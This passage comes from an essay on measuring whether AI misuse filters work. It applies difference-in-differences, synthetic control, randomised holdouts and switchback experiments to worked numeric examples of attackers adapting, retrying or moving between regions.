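A before-and-after comparison would have given an effect of −500, which wrongly includes a fall that happened in both regions. Comparing the regions only after the launch would have given −200, because the filtered region had more misuse to begin with.

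The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that misuse would have changed by the same amount in both regions if neither had the filter, even if the levels differ. "The same amount" could mean the same number of episodes or the same percentage, and Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, warn that an evaluator generally can't assume both. The comparison region lost 100 episodes, or 12.5%, so without the filter, misuse in the filtered region would have been either 900 or 875, and the effect is either −400 or −375. The gap is much wider when the regions differ more in size. If a new model doubles misuse in a small comparison region from 100 to 200, a region that started at 1,000 would have reached either 1,100 or 2,000 without the filter. Comparing percentages makes more sense if the new model lets every attacker do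 more, while comparing numbers of episodes makes more sense if about as many new attackers arrive in each region.

### Why attackers make parallel trends doubtful

Providers tend to introduce safeguards where they have a problem. In their study of American states that began to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent, Abadie and colleagues note that the parallel trends assumption rules out states passing such laws because divorce had just risen there. A separate assumption, called strong exogeneity in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018), rules out treating a group because of a recent shock. Suppose two regions each have 100 episodes of misuse a month until a jailbreak raises one of them to 150. The provider launches a filter there, and misuse returns to 100 because the jailbreak has stopped working. Difference-in-differences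 gives an effect of −50 even if the filter does nothing.

Attackers also seek out weakly protected targets, so misuse can grow faster in one group than in the other even if nobody reacts to the safeguard. Suppose a cloud reseller has lax identity checks. As word spreads, misuse there would grow by 30 episodes a month without a filter, compared with 10 in the provider's own app. The provider filters the reseller's traffic, which prevents 60 episodes every month. With the app as the comparison group, the filter appears to prevent 40 episodes in the first month, 20 in the second and none in the third. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that attackers had learned to evade it. If the provider filters the app instead and uses the reseller as the comparison group, the error has the opposite sign, so a filter whose effect is fading can look steady.

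Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, point out that the parallel trends assumption only restricts how outcomes would have changed without the treatment. Launching first where a provider expects the filter to work best therefore doesn't bias the comparison, but launching first where it expects misuse to surge does.

Callaway and Sant'Anna also allow a weaker assumption, that trends are parallel among units with the same characteristics. Suppose that, without the filter, misuse would rise by 10 episodes per 1,000 new accounts and not at all among old accounts. If 60% of accounts are new in the filtered region and 20% are new in the comparison region, misuse would rise by 6 per 1,000 accounts in the filtered region and by 2 in the comparison region. Multiplying the weight of the comparison region's new accounts by three and halving the weight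 of its old ones makes its increase 6 as well. This corrects only for characteristics that the provider records accurately, and an attacker who buys old accounts will appear in the wrong category.

### How a staggered rollout misleads when effects fade

Providers often launch a safeguard in one region after another, which gives the evaluator several comparisons. Combining them in the usual way can give a badly wrong estimate if attackers adapt. Suppose each region would have 100 episodes per period without a filter. The early region gets the filter in period two and the late region in period three. The filter prevents 60 episodes in its first period and 20 in its second.

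| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Late region | 100 | 100 | 40 |

The usual regression, which economists call two-way fixed effects, is

misuse = region effect + period effect + β × filter + error

where "filter" is 1 when a region has the filter and 0 otherwise. The region effects allow for permanent differences between regions, and the period effects allow for changes that all regions share. An evaluator would hope that β is the average effect of the filter. The true average is (−60 − 20 − 60) / 3, or about −47, but the regression gives

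β = 1 × (−60) − ½ × (−20) + ½ × (−60) = −80

This is larger than the filter's effect in any region at any time. The weights come from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, who use the same design of two groups and three periods. Each weight is based on the filter value minus the region's average and the period's average, plus the overall average. For the early region in period three, this is 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6. The other two filtered cells give 1/3 and 1/6, and dividing all three by their sum gives weights of −½, 1 and ½. Because the early region's weight in period three is negative, the filter looks better the more its effect fades there.

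The regression is averaging two comparisons. The first sets the early region against the late one between periods one and two:

(40 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −60

This is correct, because the late region had no filter yet. The second sets the late region against the early one between periods two and three:

(40 − 100) − (80 − 40) = −100

Here the early region serves as the comparison group although it already has the filter. Its misuse rose from 40 to 80 episodes because attackers were learning to evade the filter, but the regression counts that rise as a trend the late region would have shared. The resulting estimate is that the late region would have had 140 episodes without the filter, when the true number is 100.

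Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the regression always gives a weighted average of such two-group, two-period comparisons. Interpreting that average as a causal effect requires both parallel trends and effects that stay constant over time. When effects grow, the error is in the opposite direction. In this design, a filter that prevented 10 episodes of misuse in its first period and 40 in its second would get an estimate of +5, which wrongly implies that it increased misuse.

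Regions that never get the filter reduce the problem. With one such region, again at 100 episodes throughout, the weights become ½, 0 and ½ and the estimate is −60. No weight is negative any more, but the only cell in which the effect has faded now gets zero weight. With eight such regions, the estimate is about −52.

Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Abadie and colleagues think it is unlikely to cause serious problems in most studies. In their divorce data, the regression's single estimate, a small and statistically insignificant fall of 0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, is close to the average of the effects over time. But it doesn't show that the effect reversed, from a rise of about 0.3 in the first seven years to an eventual fall of about 0.4. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, by contrast, found that 40% of the weights were negative in one published dataset,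 and their corrected estimates differed significantly from the usual ones in both datasets they examined. AI safeguards are probably among the harder cases, because their effects can change within weeks and providers often extend them to everyone, which leaves few untreated users.

### Effects by adoption date and period

The solution is to estimate each effect separately, using only good comparisons, and to average afterwards. In the method of Callaway and Sant'Anna, the evaluator:

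1. groups regions by the period in which they adopted the safeguard
2. calculates, for each group and each later period, how much misuse has changed since the last period before adoption
3. subtracts the change over the same periods in regions that still don't have the safeguard
4. averages the results by time since adoption, giving larger groups more weight

With only the early and late regions, step three works once. The early region's effect in period two is −60, but by period three both regions have the filter and no comparison group remains. Goodman-Bacon (2019), in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*, describes this as a general limit of such methods: the comparison units eventually get the treatment too, and the last group to adopt has nobody left to compare with. Adding a region that never gets the filter and stays at 100 makes all three effects available:

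| Group and period | Change since before adoption | Change without the filter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region, period 2 | 40 − 100 | 0 | −60 |
| Early region, period 3 | 80 − 100 | 0 | −20 |
| Late region, period 3 | 40 − 100 | 0 | −60 |

The average effect is −60 in the first period after adoption and −20 in the second, so the fading is now visible. A provider that wants to know how long a safeguard keeps working should therefore leave at least one region without the safeguard for as long as it can justify doing so.

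Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, also estimate effects separately for each adoption group and then average them. In practice, their method differs from Callaway and Sant'Anna's mainly in its comparison group. Abraham and Sun use units that never get the treatment or those that get it last, while Callaway and Sant'Anna can use every unit that hasn't adopted yet, according to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021). Using every unit that hasn't adopted yet provides more data but requires parallel trends among more groups.

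Abraham and Sun developed their method because a common alternative, the event-study regression, can also fail. This is a single regression with a separate term for each period before and after adoption. If groups that adopted at different times respond differently, the term for one period can pick up effects from other periods, and the regression can show an effect before the launch when there was none. In survey data on 2,813 hospital patients, the usual regression suggested that going into hospital reduced people's medical spending and raised their earnings. Abraham and Sun's method gave the more plausible result that spending rose and earnings fell.

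When every region eventually gets a safeguard, an event study also has trouble measuring how the safeguard's effect fades. The analyst must then assume that the effect is zero in at least two periods, and the choice of periods determines the slope of the whole curve of estimated effects. When Abadie and colleagues removed the states that never changed their divorce law, two choices that both looked reasonable produced curves that were rotated versions of each other. With those states included, the choice made no visible difference.

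Step four can also mislead, because the set of regions being averaged changes over time. Suppose region A adopts the filter in period two, with an effect of −80 that period and −60 the next. Region B adopts it in period three, the last in the data, with an effect of −20. The average effect is −50 in the first period with the filter but −60 in the second, when only region A remains. The filter seems to improve with time, even though its effect shrank in the only region observed twice. Callaway and Sant'Anna therefore recommend averaging only over groups that have data for every period in the comparison. Here that leaves only region A, whose effect shrinks from −80 to −60.

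### Comparison regions that attackers can reach

These repairs correct how the evaluator combines comparisons, but each comparison still assumes no interference and no anticipation. Misuse that moves into the comparison group makes the filter look more effective than it is, as in the trial that filtered half of a service's accounts.

Anticipation can distort two estimates. Suppose attackers in the late region learn that the filter is coming and hurry to finish their work, which raises that region's count in period two from 100 to 120. If the late region is the comparison group, the early region's first estimated effect becomes −80 rather than −60. The 120 is also the late region's own baseline, so a fall to 40 in period three looks like an effect of −80 rather than −60. Using period one as the baseline and only the never-filtered region for comparison would correct both estimates, provided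 that attackers didn't react even earlier. Abraham and Sun consider the no-anticipation assumption plausible when units don't know their future treatment, which is a reason for a provider to keep the order of its rollout secret.

Interference is harder to avoid, because avoiding it can make parallel trends less likely. A neighbouring region with the same language, prices and models is likely to have similar trends, but displaced attackers can also move there most easily. They are less likely to move to a distant market, but its trends are more likely to differ. An evaluator can estimate the effect with both comparison groups. If the nearby one gives a much larger estimate, attackers may have moved there.

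### Stack Exchange's bans on AI-written answers

Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, run largely by volunteer moderators. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and by April 2023 eighteen communities had banned AI-written content, each on its own date. Moderators used detection software and their own judgement to remove it, and could suspend the people who posted it. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) used the different ban dates as a staggered design. The researchers matched communities on age, activity, subject and other characteristics, which left 15 with a ban and 85 without, and followed them until 8 April 2023.

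The table gives the effects estimated by the usual regression and by Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which here uses communities that had not yet banned AI content as the comparison group. "Quick answers" is the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The percentages are approximate because the regression uses logarithms.

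| Outcome | Usual regression | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, all communities | +13%* | +7% |
| Quick answers, all communities | −3.3 points* | −2.3 points |
| Questions, outside science and technology | +22%* | +17%* |
| Quick answers, outside science and technology | −6.7 points* | −11.4 points* |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the bans increased the number of questions but slowed answers. For the whole network, neither result remains significant under the method designed for staggered rollouts. The new estimates are less precise, so they don't show that the original ones were wrong. The 95% interval for questions runs from about −6% to +23%, which includes the original estimate of 13%. The findings are better supported for communities outside science and technology, where both methods give significant effects in the same direction.

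Treated communities typically had only about five weeks of data from before their bans, and ChatGPT was spreading fast during those weeks. Communities with and without bans also differed significantly in question volume in several weeks more than eight weeks before a ban. Ma and colleagues consider this less worrying because those weeks are so early and show no consistent pattern. But only communities that adopted bans late have data from that early, so the evidence on earlier trends comes from a minority of the 15.

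The most relevant outcome for evaluating a safeguard is the amount of AI-written content itself. Ma and colleagues ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and counted as AI-written the 3.6% that it rated more than 90% likely to be so. Before the bans, this share was similar in both groups of communities. Afterwards it fell sharply where there was a ban and rose slightly elsewhere. The bans probably reduced AI-written answers, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. People who expected a suspension had a reason to disguise AI text, which would make the detector miss a larger share of it only where there was a ban. The slight rise elsewhere could come from people taking their AI answers to other communities or from more people using ChatGPT.

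### Building a comparison from several services

Sometimes only one region or service gets the safeguard and no single alternative resembles it. Synthetic control combines several alternatives into a weighted average that matches the treated unit's history before the launch. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. In this example, a service launches a filter in month four, and three other services have no such filter:

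| | Weight | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 0.75 | 80 | 100 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Service B | 0.25 | 160 | 140 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Service C | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted average | | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 160 |
| Service with the filter | | 100 | 110 | 130 | 90 | 130 |

The weighted average matches the filtered service exactly in the first three months, although neither A nor B does alone. The average's later values serve as the counterfactual, so the effect is −60 in month four and −30 in month five.

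To judge whether such gaps could arise by chance, the evaluator runs a placebo test, repeating the procedure for each of the other services as if it had launched a filter in month four. None of them did, so any gap must have another cause. A placebo gap means little if the weighted average already fitted that service badly before the launch, so evaluators usually divide the later gap by the earlier one. If the real filter produces the largest ratio among 20 services, that would happen by chance about one time in 20. With the four services in the example, it would happen by chance one time in four, so this test can't provide strong evidence.

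The small number of AI providers is therefore a serious limitation, and providers rarely publish misuse counts that others could use. A provider can get more units by treating countries, products or types of account separately. It also needs a long history, because three months of data are easy to match by coincidence. Displacement is a particular problem because services whose misuse rose and fell together in the past may well share the same attackers, and these services tend to get large weights. If 20 episodes move from the filtered service to service A, the weighted average rises by 15 and the filter appears to prevent 15 more episodes than it did.

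### Hidden differences that start to matter more

Difference-in-differences can handle hidden differences between groups as long as their influence on the outcome stays the same. *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which that influence changes. Suppose one region has 40 skilled operators and another has 10, and each operator causes one episode of misuse a month. A more capable model then lets each of them cause three. Without any safeguard, monthly misuse would rise by 80 episodes in the first region and 20 in the second. If the provider launched a filter in the first region that month, the comparison would understate the filter's effect by 60 episodes.

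Park and colleagues address how to estimate a drug's long-term effect when a randomised trial ends and the control group starts taking the drug too. Researchers must then use untreated patients from outside the trial for comparison. A provider faces the same problem if it tests a filter on half of its users and then extends it to everyone. The outside group may differ from the trial group in hidden characteristics. Untreated outcomes may also differ between the two groups even for people with identical characteristics, which Park and colleagues call outcome drift. They assume parallel trends only among people who share observed and hidden characteristics.

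The method uses two stand-ins for the hidden characteristic. The first should be related to how outcomes change but not affected by which group a person is in. For online services, Park and colleagues suggest past use of unrelated features. The second should be related to which group a person is in but have no direct influence on how outcomes change, and for this they suggest network delay. Both are harder to trust when studying attackers, who can fake a usage history or route their traffic through another country.

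The method worked well in simulations and in a partly simulated Alzheimer's trial, including cases where standard methods may be biased. But it assumes no interference, so it would not correct for attackers who move to the outside service.

### Testing earlier trends and allowing for divergence

Evaluators usually defend the parallel-trends assumption by showing that the groups had similar trends before the launch. The economist Jonathan Roth has shown that such tests often miss differences large enough to matter. Suppose misuse in the filtered region was growing by 5 more episodes a month than in the comparison region, and the evaluator measures this difference with a standard error of 4. A test at the usual 5% level would miss it about three times in four. Six months after the launch, the difference in growth would have added 30 episodes to the estimate.

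Roth also found that relying on the test can increase bias. When trends truly differ, a study passes only if random noise hides the difference. The same noise affects the baseline from which the evaluator measures the effect, so the studies that pass can be more biased on average than all studies together. Even if the trends match perfectly before the launch, a new model or jailbreak can affect two regions differently afterwards.

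Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed replacing this pass-or-fail test with a range. The evaluator finds the largest divergence between the two groups from one period to the next before the launch, then assumes that divergence afterwards was at most M times as large. Take the early region from the staggered rollout, with effects of −60 and −20, and suppose that the largest earlier divergence was 10 episodes. Any divergence adds up over time, so the range is twice as wide in the second period. Leaving sampling error aside, the results are:

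| M | First period | Second period | Amount of fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −20 | 40 |
| 1 | −70 to −50 | −40 to 0 | 30 to 50 |
| 2 | −80 to −40 | −60 to +20 | 20 to 60 |

At M = 1, the filter may already have stopped working by the second period. The evidence that its effect faded is stronger, because that conclusion depends on only one further period of divergence and holds at any M below 4. An evaluator could therefore be fairly sure that attackers were adapting without knowing whether the filter still prevented anything.

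Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for groups that were already diverging steadily. It extends the pre-launch trend past the launch and limits how much the slope can change from one period to the next. This suits the reseller with lax identity checks, where misuse was already growing faster for a known reason.

The data from around the launch don't determine the right M, but a provider can get some guidance from its log of earlier surges. If a past jailbreak moved one region by 40 episodes relative to the others, and the months before the launch were quiet, then M should be at least 4. At that value, another such surge could explain all of the apparent fading.

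## Randomise who gets the safeguard, and when

Researchers use difference-in-differences and synthetic control to look for a fair comparison after a rollout. A provider that controls its own rollout can create a fair comparison in advance by choosing at random who gets the safeguard. A surge in misuse is then as likely to hit protected accounts as unprotected ones, and the provider's reasons for launching in one place rather than another no longer affect the comparison. Randomisation doesn't stop attackers from reacting to the experiment itself, though.

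### What to randomise

| What the provider randomises | What the comparison estimates | How attackers can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Single accounts | How well the filter stops an attempt | Retry from another account |
| Groups of linked accounts | Effect on an operator | Use accounts that the provider hasn't linked |
| Regions | Effect of covering everyone | Route traffic through another region |
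| Blocks of time | Effect on the whole service | Wait until the filter is off |
| Order of a rollout | Effect in the first weeks or months | Hurry, or open spare accounts, before their turn |
| Strictness of a threshold | Effect of a slightly stricter filter | Look for the more lenient accounts |

A provider could randomise strictness by blocking requests with a risk score above 0.7 on half of its accounts and above 0.8 on the rest. Only requests that score between 0.7 and 0.8 get different treatment, so every account keeps most of its protection. The result doesn't show the effect of the filter as a whole.

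A random rollout order makes parallel trends hold on average, but the evaluator still has to compare accounts from the same period. Providers often increase the protected share in stages, and The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) warns that this biases the results if conditions also change over time. Suppose 10,000 new accounts open each week and a provider tests a filter that does nothing. In week one, misuse surges to 20 episodes per 1,000 new accounts, and 10% of them have the filter. In week two, misuse falls to 10 per 1,000, and 50% have it. Over both weeks, the 6,000 protected accounts have 70 episodes and the 14,000 others have 230, so the useless filter seems to reduce misuse by 29%. Comparing the two groups within each week, then averaging the differences, gives the correct estimate of zero.

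### Blocked attackers who try again

Suppose a provider assigns accounts at random to two equal arms and runs a filter in one of them. Each arm receives 100 attempts at misuse, and the filter blocks 60% of the attempts it sees. Each of the 60 blocked attackers then tries once more from a new account, which the provider also assigns at random, so 30 retries land in each arm. The number of successes is

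protected arm: 40 + 12 = 52

open arm: 100 + 30 = 130

The protected arm has 60% fewer successes. But if the provider filtered every account, 40 of 100 attackers would succeed on their first try and 24 of the other 60 on their second. Successes would fall 36%, from 100 to 64.

The 60% correctly estimates the share of attempts that the filter blocks, but it misstates what a full launch would achieve. This is because the open arm includes 30 successes by attackers whom the filter had blocked, and the protected arm would have had 12 more successes if all the retries had stayed there. A larger trial would give the same 60% with a narrower margin of error.

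### Keeping each operator in one arm

If the provider recognises each new account that a blocked operator opens and puts it in the same arm as the operator's earlier accounts, the protected arm ends with 64 successes and the open arm with 100. The comparison then gives the full-deployment effect, a 36% reduction. The provider should therefore randomise groups of linked accounts and assign later accounts to their group's existing arm.

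Missed links bring the error back. If the provider links only half of the replacement accounts and the rest land at random, the arms end with 58 and 115 successes, a reduction of 50%. With 80% linked, the estimate is 42%. Wrongly grouping unrelated accounts is less serious because it leaves the estimate unbiased. It does reduce the number of independent groups, however. A proxy network with 20,000 accounts counts as one group, and if it produces most of the misuse, the result depends largely on which arm it lands in. The provider also has to look for links equally hard in both arms. If each block triggers an investigation, the provider will find more links among protected accounts, and the arms will differ for a reason other than the filter.

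Randomising individual accounts works worst for the busiest operators. An operator with ten accounts has only a 1 in 512 chance of having them all in the same arm. Advertising researchers have the same problem when they randomise cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* found that people with cookies in both arms of an experiment were more engaged and spent more.

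In advertising, though, the error often has the opposite sign. Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, used Facebook data to show that randomising cookies understates the effect of advertisements by a factor of about three. An advertisement that someone sees in one browser can also increase what they buy through another, which may be in the control group. A safeguard would work like this if blocking one account made its operator more cautious on all of them. Suppose each operator has three accounts, and each one the provider filters cuts misuse on all three by 10% of its original level. Comparing accounts would show a reduction of 10%, while filtering all three would achieve 30%. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) shows that the bias from split identities can go in either direction and doesn't disappear with more data. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether blocked attackers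 mostly try again or become more cautious before deciding which way to correct an account-level result.

### Varying the protected share across regions

A provider that can't link accounts reliably can randomise in two stages. It first assigns each region a share of accounts to protect, then picks that share of accounts at random within the region. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, call this a randomised saturation design. If attackers in the retry example stay in their own region, the results are:

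| Share of accounts protected | Successes per 100 attackers in the region | Reduction compared with an unprotected region | Reduction compared with open accounts in the same region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | – | – |
| 25% | 98 | 2% | 60% |
| 50% | 91 | 9% | 60% |
| 75% | 80 | 20% | 60% |
| 100% | 64 | 36% | – |

Comparing accounts within a region gives 60% at every share, so an evaluator who relied on that comparison would not notice the error. Comparing fully protected regions with unprotected ones gives the correct 36%. The results at intermediate shares show that partial protection achieves little as long as open accounts are easy to get. Extrapolating from those results can mislead, because an evaluator who doubled the 9% from half-protected regions would predict 18% for a full launch instead of 36%.

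The design assumes that attackers don't cross regional borders, but anyone can do so by masking their location. Baird and colleagues prove that varying the share of protected accounts between regions, which reveals these spillovers, makes it harder to detect the simple difference between protected and unprotected accounts. A provider with eight regions would struggle to estimate both the spillovers and that difference.

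*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) covers platforms that don't know who influences whom or which accounts are human, and have only a probability that each account is human. The method forms subgroups that differ in this probability and in how much treatment they received, fits a model to the subgroups' average outcomes over time, and uses it to predict what would happen if everyone were treated. A provider could try this with the probability that an attacker runs each account. However, the method has been tested only on a simulated platform in the paper, and its model has a fixed population, whereas blocked attackers keep opening new accounts.

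### Counting what follows each assignment

Another solution keeps the simple account-level trial and changes what the evaluator counts. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2026) credits each assignment with everything that happens on the whole service over the next k periods, not only with its immediate outcome. Retries in those periods then count against the filter whichever account they come from, so the provider doesn't have to link accounts.

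In the retry example, a first attempt that meets the filter succeeds with probability 0.4. Otherwise it leads to a retry, which succeeds 70% of the time on average because it may land in either arm. The expected number of successes is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, compared with 1 in the open arm, so protecting a first attempt prevents 0.18 episodes. Protecting a retry prevents 0.6, because nobody tries a third time. For every 100 first attempts in the trial there are 30 retries, and

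100 × 0.18 + 30 × 0.6 = 36

This is the full-deployment effect. The match is exact only because the example is so simple, and in general the method gives an approximation.

The choice of k strongly affects the error. In one simulation by Johari and colleagues, counting only immediate outcomes gave an average error of 49% of the true effect. Including three further periods reduced this to 23%, but including ten raised it to 47%, because a longer window adds more unrelated noise. Any window short enough to be useful would miss an attacker who retries after a month. The method also assumes that the effects of past treatments gradually fade, but attackers don't forget a jailbreak that the filter led them to discover.

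### Switching the safeguard on and off

In a switchback experiment, the provider randomly turns the safeguard on or off for the whole service each day, so a blocked attacker can't move to an unprotected part of the service that day. Ride-hailing companies use this design to test prices, since giving some drivers in a city a new price would affect the others.

The main difficulty is carry-over, the influence of earlier periods on the current one. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that it lasts for a known number of periods, m. Their estimate uses only the periods when the treatment had also been the same for the previous m periods:

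estimate = average of [Y_t × on_t / P(on_t) − Y_t × off_t / P(off_t)]

Here Y_t is misuse in period t, and on_t is 1 if the filter was on in that period and the m before it, and 0 otherwise. P(on_t) is the probability that the design makes on_t equal 1, and off_t is defined the same way for periods when the filter was off. If the m + 1 periods span two fair coin flips, for example, the probability is 1/4, so the count gets a weight of 4. If the provider flips the coin too often, few periods are usable because the filter rarely stays on or off for m + 1 periods in a row, but flipping too rarely leaves few independent periods. Bojinov and colleagues show that the best compromise is to flip a fair coin about once every m periods, with longer blocks at the start and end. In a 12-week experiment with m = 2, the provider would flip the coin in weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9.

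The effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing service typically fades within an hour or two, but attackers can remember what they learn from a filter for much longer. Suppose the provider in the four-month example had run its filter only in months one and three, and attackers learned only while it was on and forgot nothing in between. There would be 200 episodes of misuse in month one, 350 in month three, and 1,000 in each of the other two months. Comparing the months with and without the filter would show a reduction of about 73%, whereas the reduction with the filter always on was 59%. The switchback overstates the effect of an always-on filter because attackers get half as much practice against it.

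Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, assume that carry-over fades at a steady rate, not that it ends by a fixed date. Under this assumption, a standard switchback needs about eight times as many periods to halve its error, compared with four times without carry-over. Discarding a burn-in period after each switch removes most of this penalty. But their assumption excludes effects that accumulate or persist, such as attackers' learning. If attackers take four months to adapt, the provider would have to discard the four months after each switch, leaving very few usable blocks in a year.

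Attackers can also wait. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024), in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, study a shop that switches at random between a normal price and a small discount. Customers who arrive on a full-price day may hold off, which lowers sales on that day and raises them on the next discount day. In the simplest version of the model, the shop overestimates customers' sensitivity to price by a factor of

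1 + q × γ / (1 − γ)

where q is the chance of a discount and γ is the value customers place on a purchase next period relative to one now. With q = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.5 times the true value. With γ = 0.9 it is 5.5 times. This is the better case, in which the shop can tell delayed purchases from immediate ones.

Keeping the schedule secret doesn't solve this. Bojinov and colleagues argue that people can't react to future treatments they don't know about, but the customers in this model wait without knowing when the next discount will come, because they know one will come eventually. An attacker who gets a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday can likewise learn that a filter will eventually be relaxed again. Wu and colleagues prove that no analysis of a two-price experiment can remove the bias, however long the experiment runs, because impatient customers who care a lot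 about price produce the same data as patient ones who care less. Adding a third price solves the problem, since comparing the two price steps shows how much people are waiting. A provider could similarly use three levels of strictness, but the proof covers small price changes, and turning a filter off is a large change.

Switchbacks are therefore best suited to safeguards that attackers can't learn much about and misuse that they can't postpone. Other changes made during the experiment can also bias the results. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats simultaneous experiments as a separate source of bias, and AI providers often change models and prices.

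### What happens after the first weeks

Two randomised trials of law enforcement followed people long enough to see them adapt. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied Chile's September ban on selling hake, a threatened fish. The government sent inspectors to randomly chosen markets and randomly varied how often they came and how predictable their visits were. Researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy the fish, so their measure of illegal sales didn't depend on what inspectors found. Inspections reduced sales, but those on a predictable schedule became less effective over time as vendors moved sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections were less effective than infrequent ones, apparently because vendors learned more about how to avoid a fine with each visit. Many vendors hid their hake and sold it to customers who asked.

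In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomised police checks for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. In the main phase, 123 of 183 police stations held checkpoints and the rest were the comparison group, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some stations always used the road that their chief considered best, while others rotated among three roads. Rotating checkpoints reduced deaths at night by 25%, and fixed ones had no significant effect. The number of drunk drivers caught per night at fixed checkpoints fell over time, which could have been mistaken for success. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting accidents across each station's whole area, including the roads that drivers could switch to.

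A two-week trial of either policy would have been little use for predicting what happened later. A short trial of a filter likewise measures its effect before attackers have adapted.

A provider can see the effect fade by launching the filter for nearly everyone and keeping a small random holdout without it. Suppose the holdout is 5% of operators, each operator stays in one arm, and episodes are independent. The holdout has about 50 episodes a month, while the protected 95% has 190 in month one and 570 in month four. Allowing for chance, the estimated reduction is between 73% and 85% in month one and between 20% and 55% in month four, so the effect has clearly faded. With a 1% holdout, the ranges are 62% to 89% and −12% to 68%, and the evaluator couldn't be sure that the effect had changed. Real holdouts would have to be larger because a few operators usually cause many episodes.

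A lasting holdout can also attract attackers, who may share or sell access to the accounts without the filter if they discover which ones they are. Misuse in the holdout then rises, so the filter seems to be getting more effective even though it is failing. Drawing a new holdout every few months makes the unfiltered accounts harder to find, but the operators newly moved into the holdout have already adapted to the filter. The comparison then measures the effect of keeping the filter rather than removing it.

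### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

One objection to a holdout is that it permits misuse the provider could have stopped. In the example, a 5% holdout would allow about 118 extra episodes over four months. Most victims of fraud or hacking aren't the provider's customers, so customers' consent to experiments doesn't cover them.

Withholding a safeguard for a test allows some misuse, but an untested safeguard may do nothing. Police chiefs in Rajasthan chose their best roads for checkpoints, and checkpoints fixed there had no significant effect. In Chile, more frequent inspections seemed like an improvement but made things worse. A safeguard that doesn't work still blocks honest users, and the provider may think it has dealt with the problem. Testing can also prevent more misuse than it allows. Retraining the filter at the start of month three raised the number of episodes prevented from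 2,350 to 2,900. If the provider retrains because of what a 5% holdout shows, the filter prevents 95% of 2,900 episodes, or 2,755, which is 405 more than without the test. A provider that would retrain on a fixed schedule anyway gains much less from the test.

This reply is convincing for spam but weak for help with weapons, where one extra episode could outweigh anything the provider learns. It also holds only if there is real doubt about whether the safeguard works and the provider will act on the answer. The objection is much weaker when resources are scarce, because some people go without protection whatever happens and choosing them by lot adds no harm. That applies to identity checks that staff review by hand, as it did to Rajasthan's stations, which could manage at most three checkpoints a week. It doesn't apply to most filters, because covering the last 5% of accounts costs little.

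Several designs reduce the harm:

- **Randomised delay.** Everyone gets the filter within, say, two months, in random order. In month two, the provider can compare operators who have just met the filter with those who have faced it for a month. If a jailbreak has spread on forums, though, both groups will do equally well against the filter, and the comparison will miss what attackers have learned.
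- **Logging without blocking.** The filter runs on the holdout and records what it would have blocked, so staff can step in when a case is dangerous. They have to record each intervention, because it lowers misuse in the holdout and makes the filter look less effective. Used alone before a launch, logging shows how many honest users the filter would block, but attackers have nothing to react to yet.
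- **Low-severity tests.** The provider withholds the filter only for misuse such as spam, and keeps it on for everything more dangerous. The result may not carry over to serious attackers, who are probably more skilled and more persistent.

For most filters, a randomised delay followed by a small holdout limited to low-severity misuse is a reasonable choice. Before launch, the provider should decide what level of misuse in the holdout would lead it to end the test early, because the people running an experiment have a reason to let it continue.

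## Estimate the effect of a safeguard that is adjusted in response to attacks

Most providers tighten a filter when attacks increase and relax it in quiet periods to spare honest users. Attackers then react to the new setting, so this month's setting influences next month's attack pressure (the number and skill of misuse attempts before the safeguard blocks any). An evaluator who has only the provider's records must separate the filter's effect on misuse from the attacks' effect on the filter. A provider can remove the second effect by setting strictness at random.

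Medicine has the same problem. Doctors tended to give zidovudine, an early HIV drug, to sicker patients. In one group of men with HIV, those who took it died at 3.6 times the rate of those who didn't. Adjusting for the men's health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. The second method below, weighting, also accounted for later changes in their health and reduced the ratio to 0.7.

### A filter with two settings

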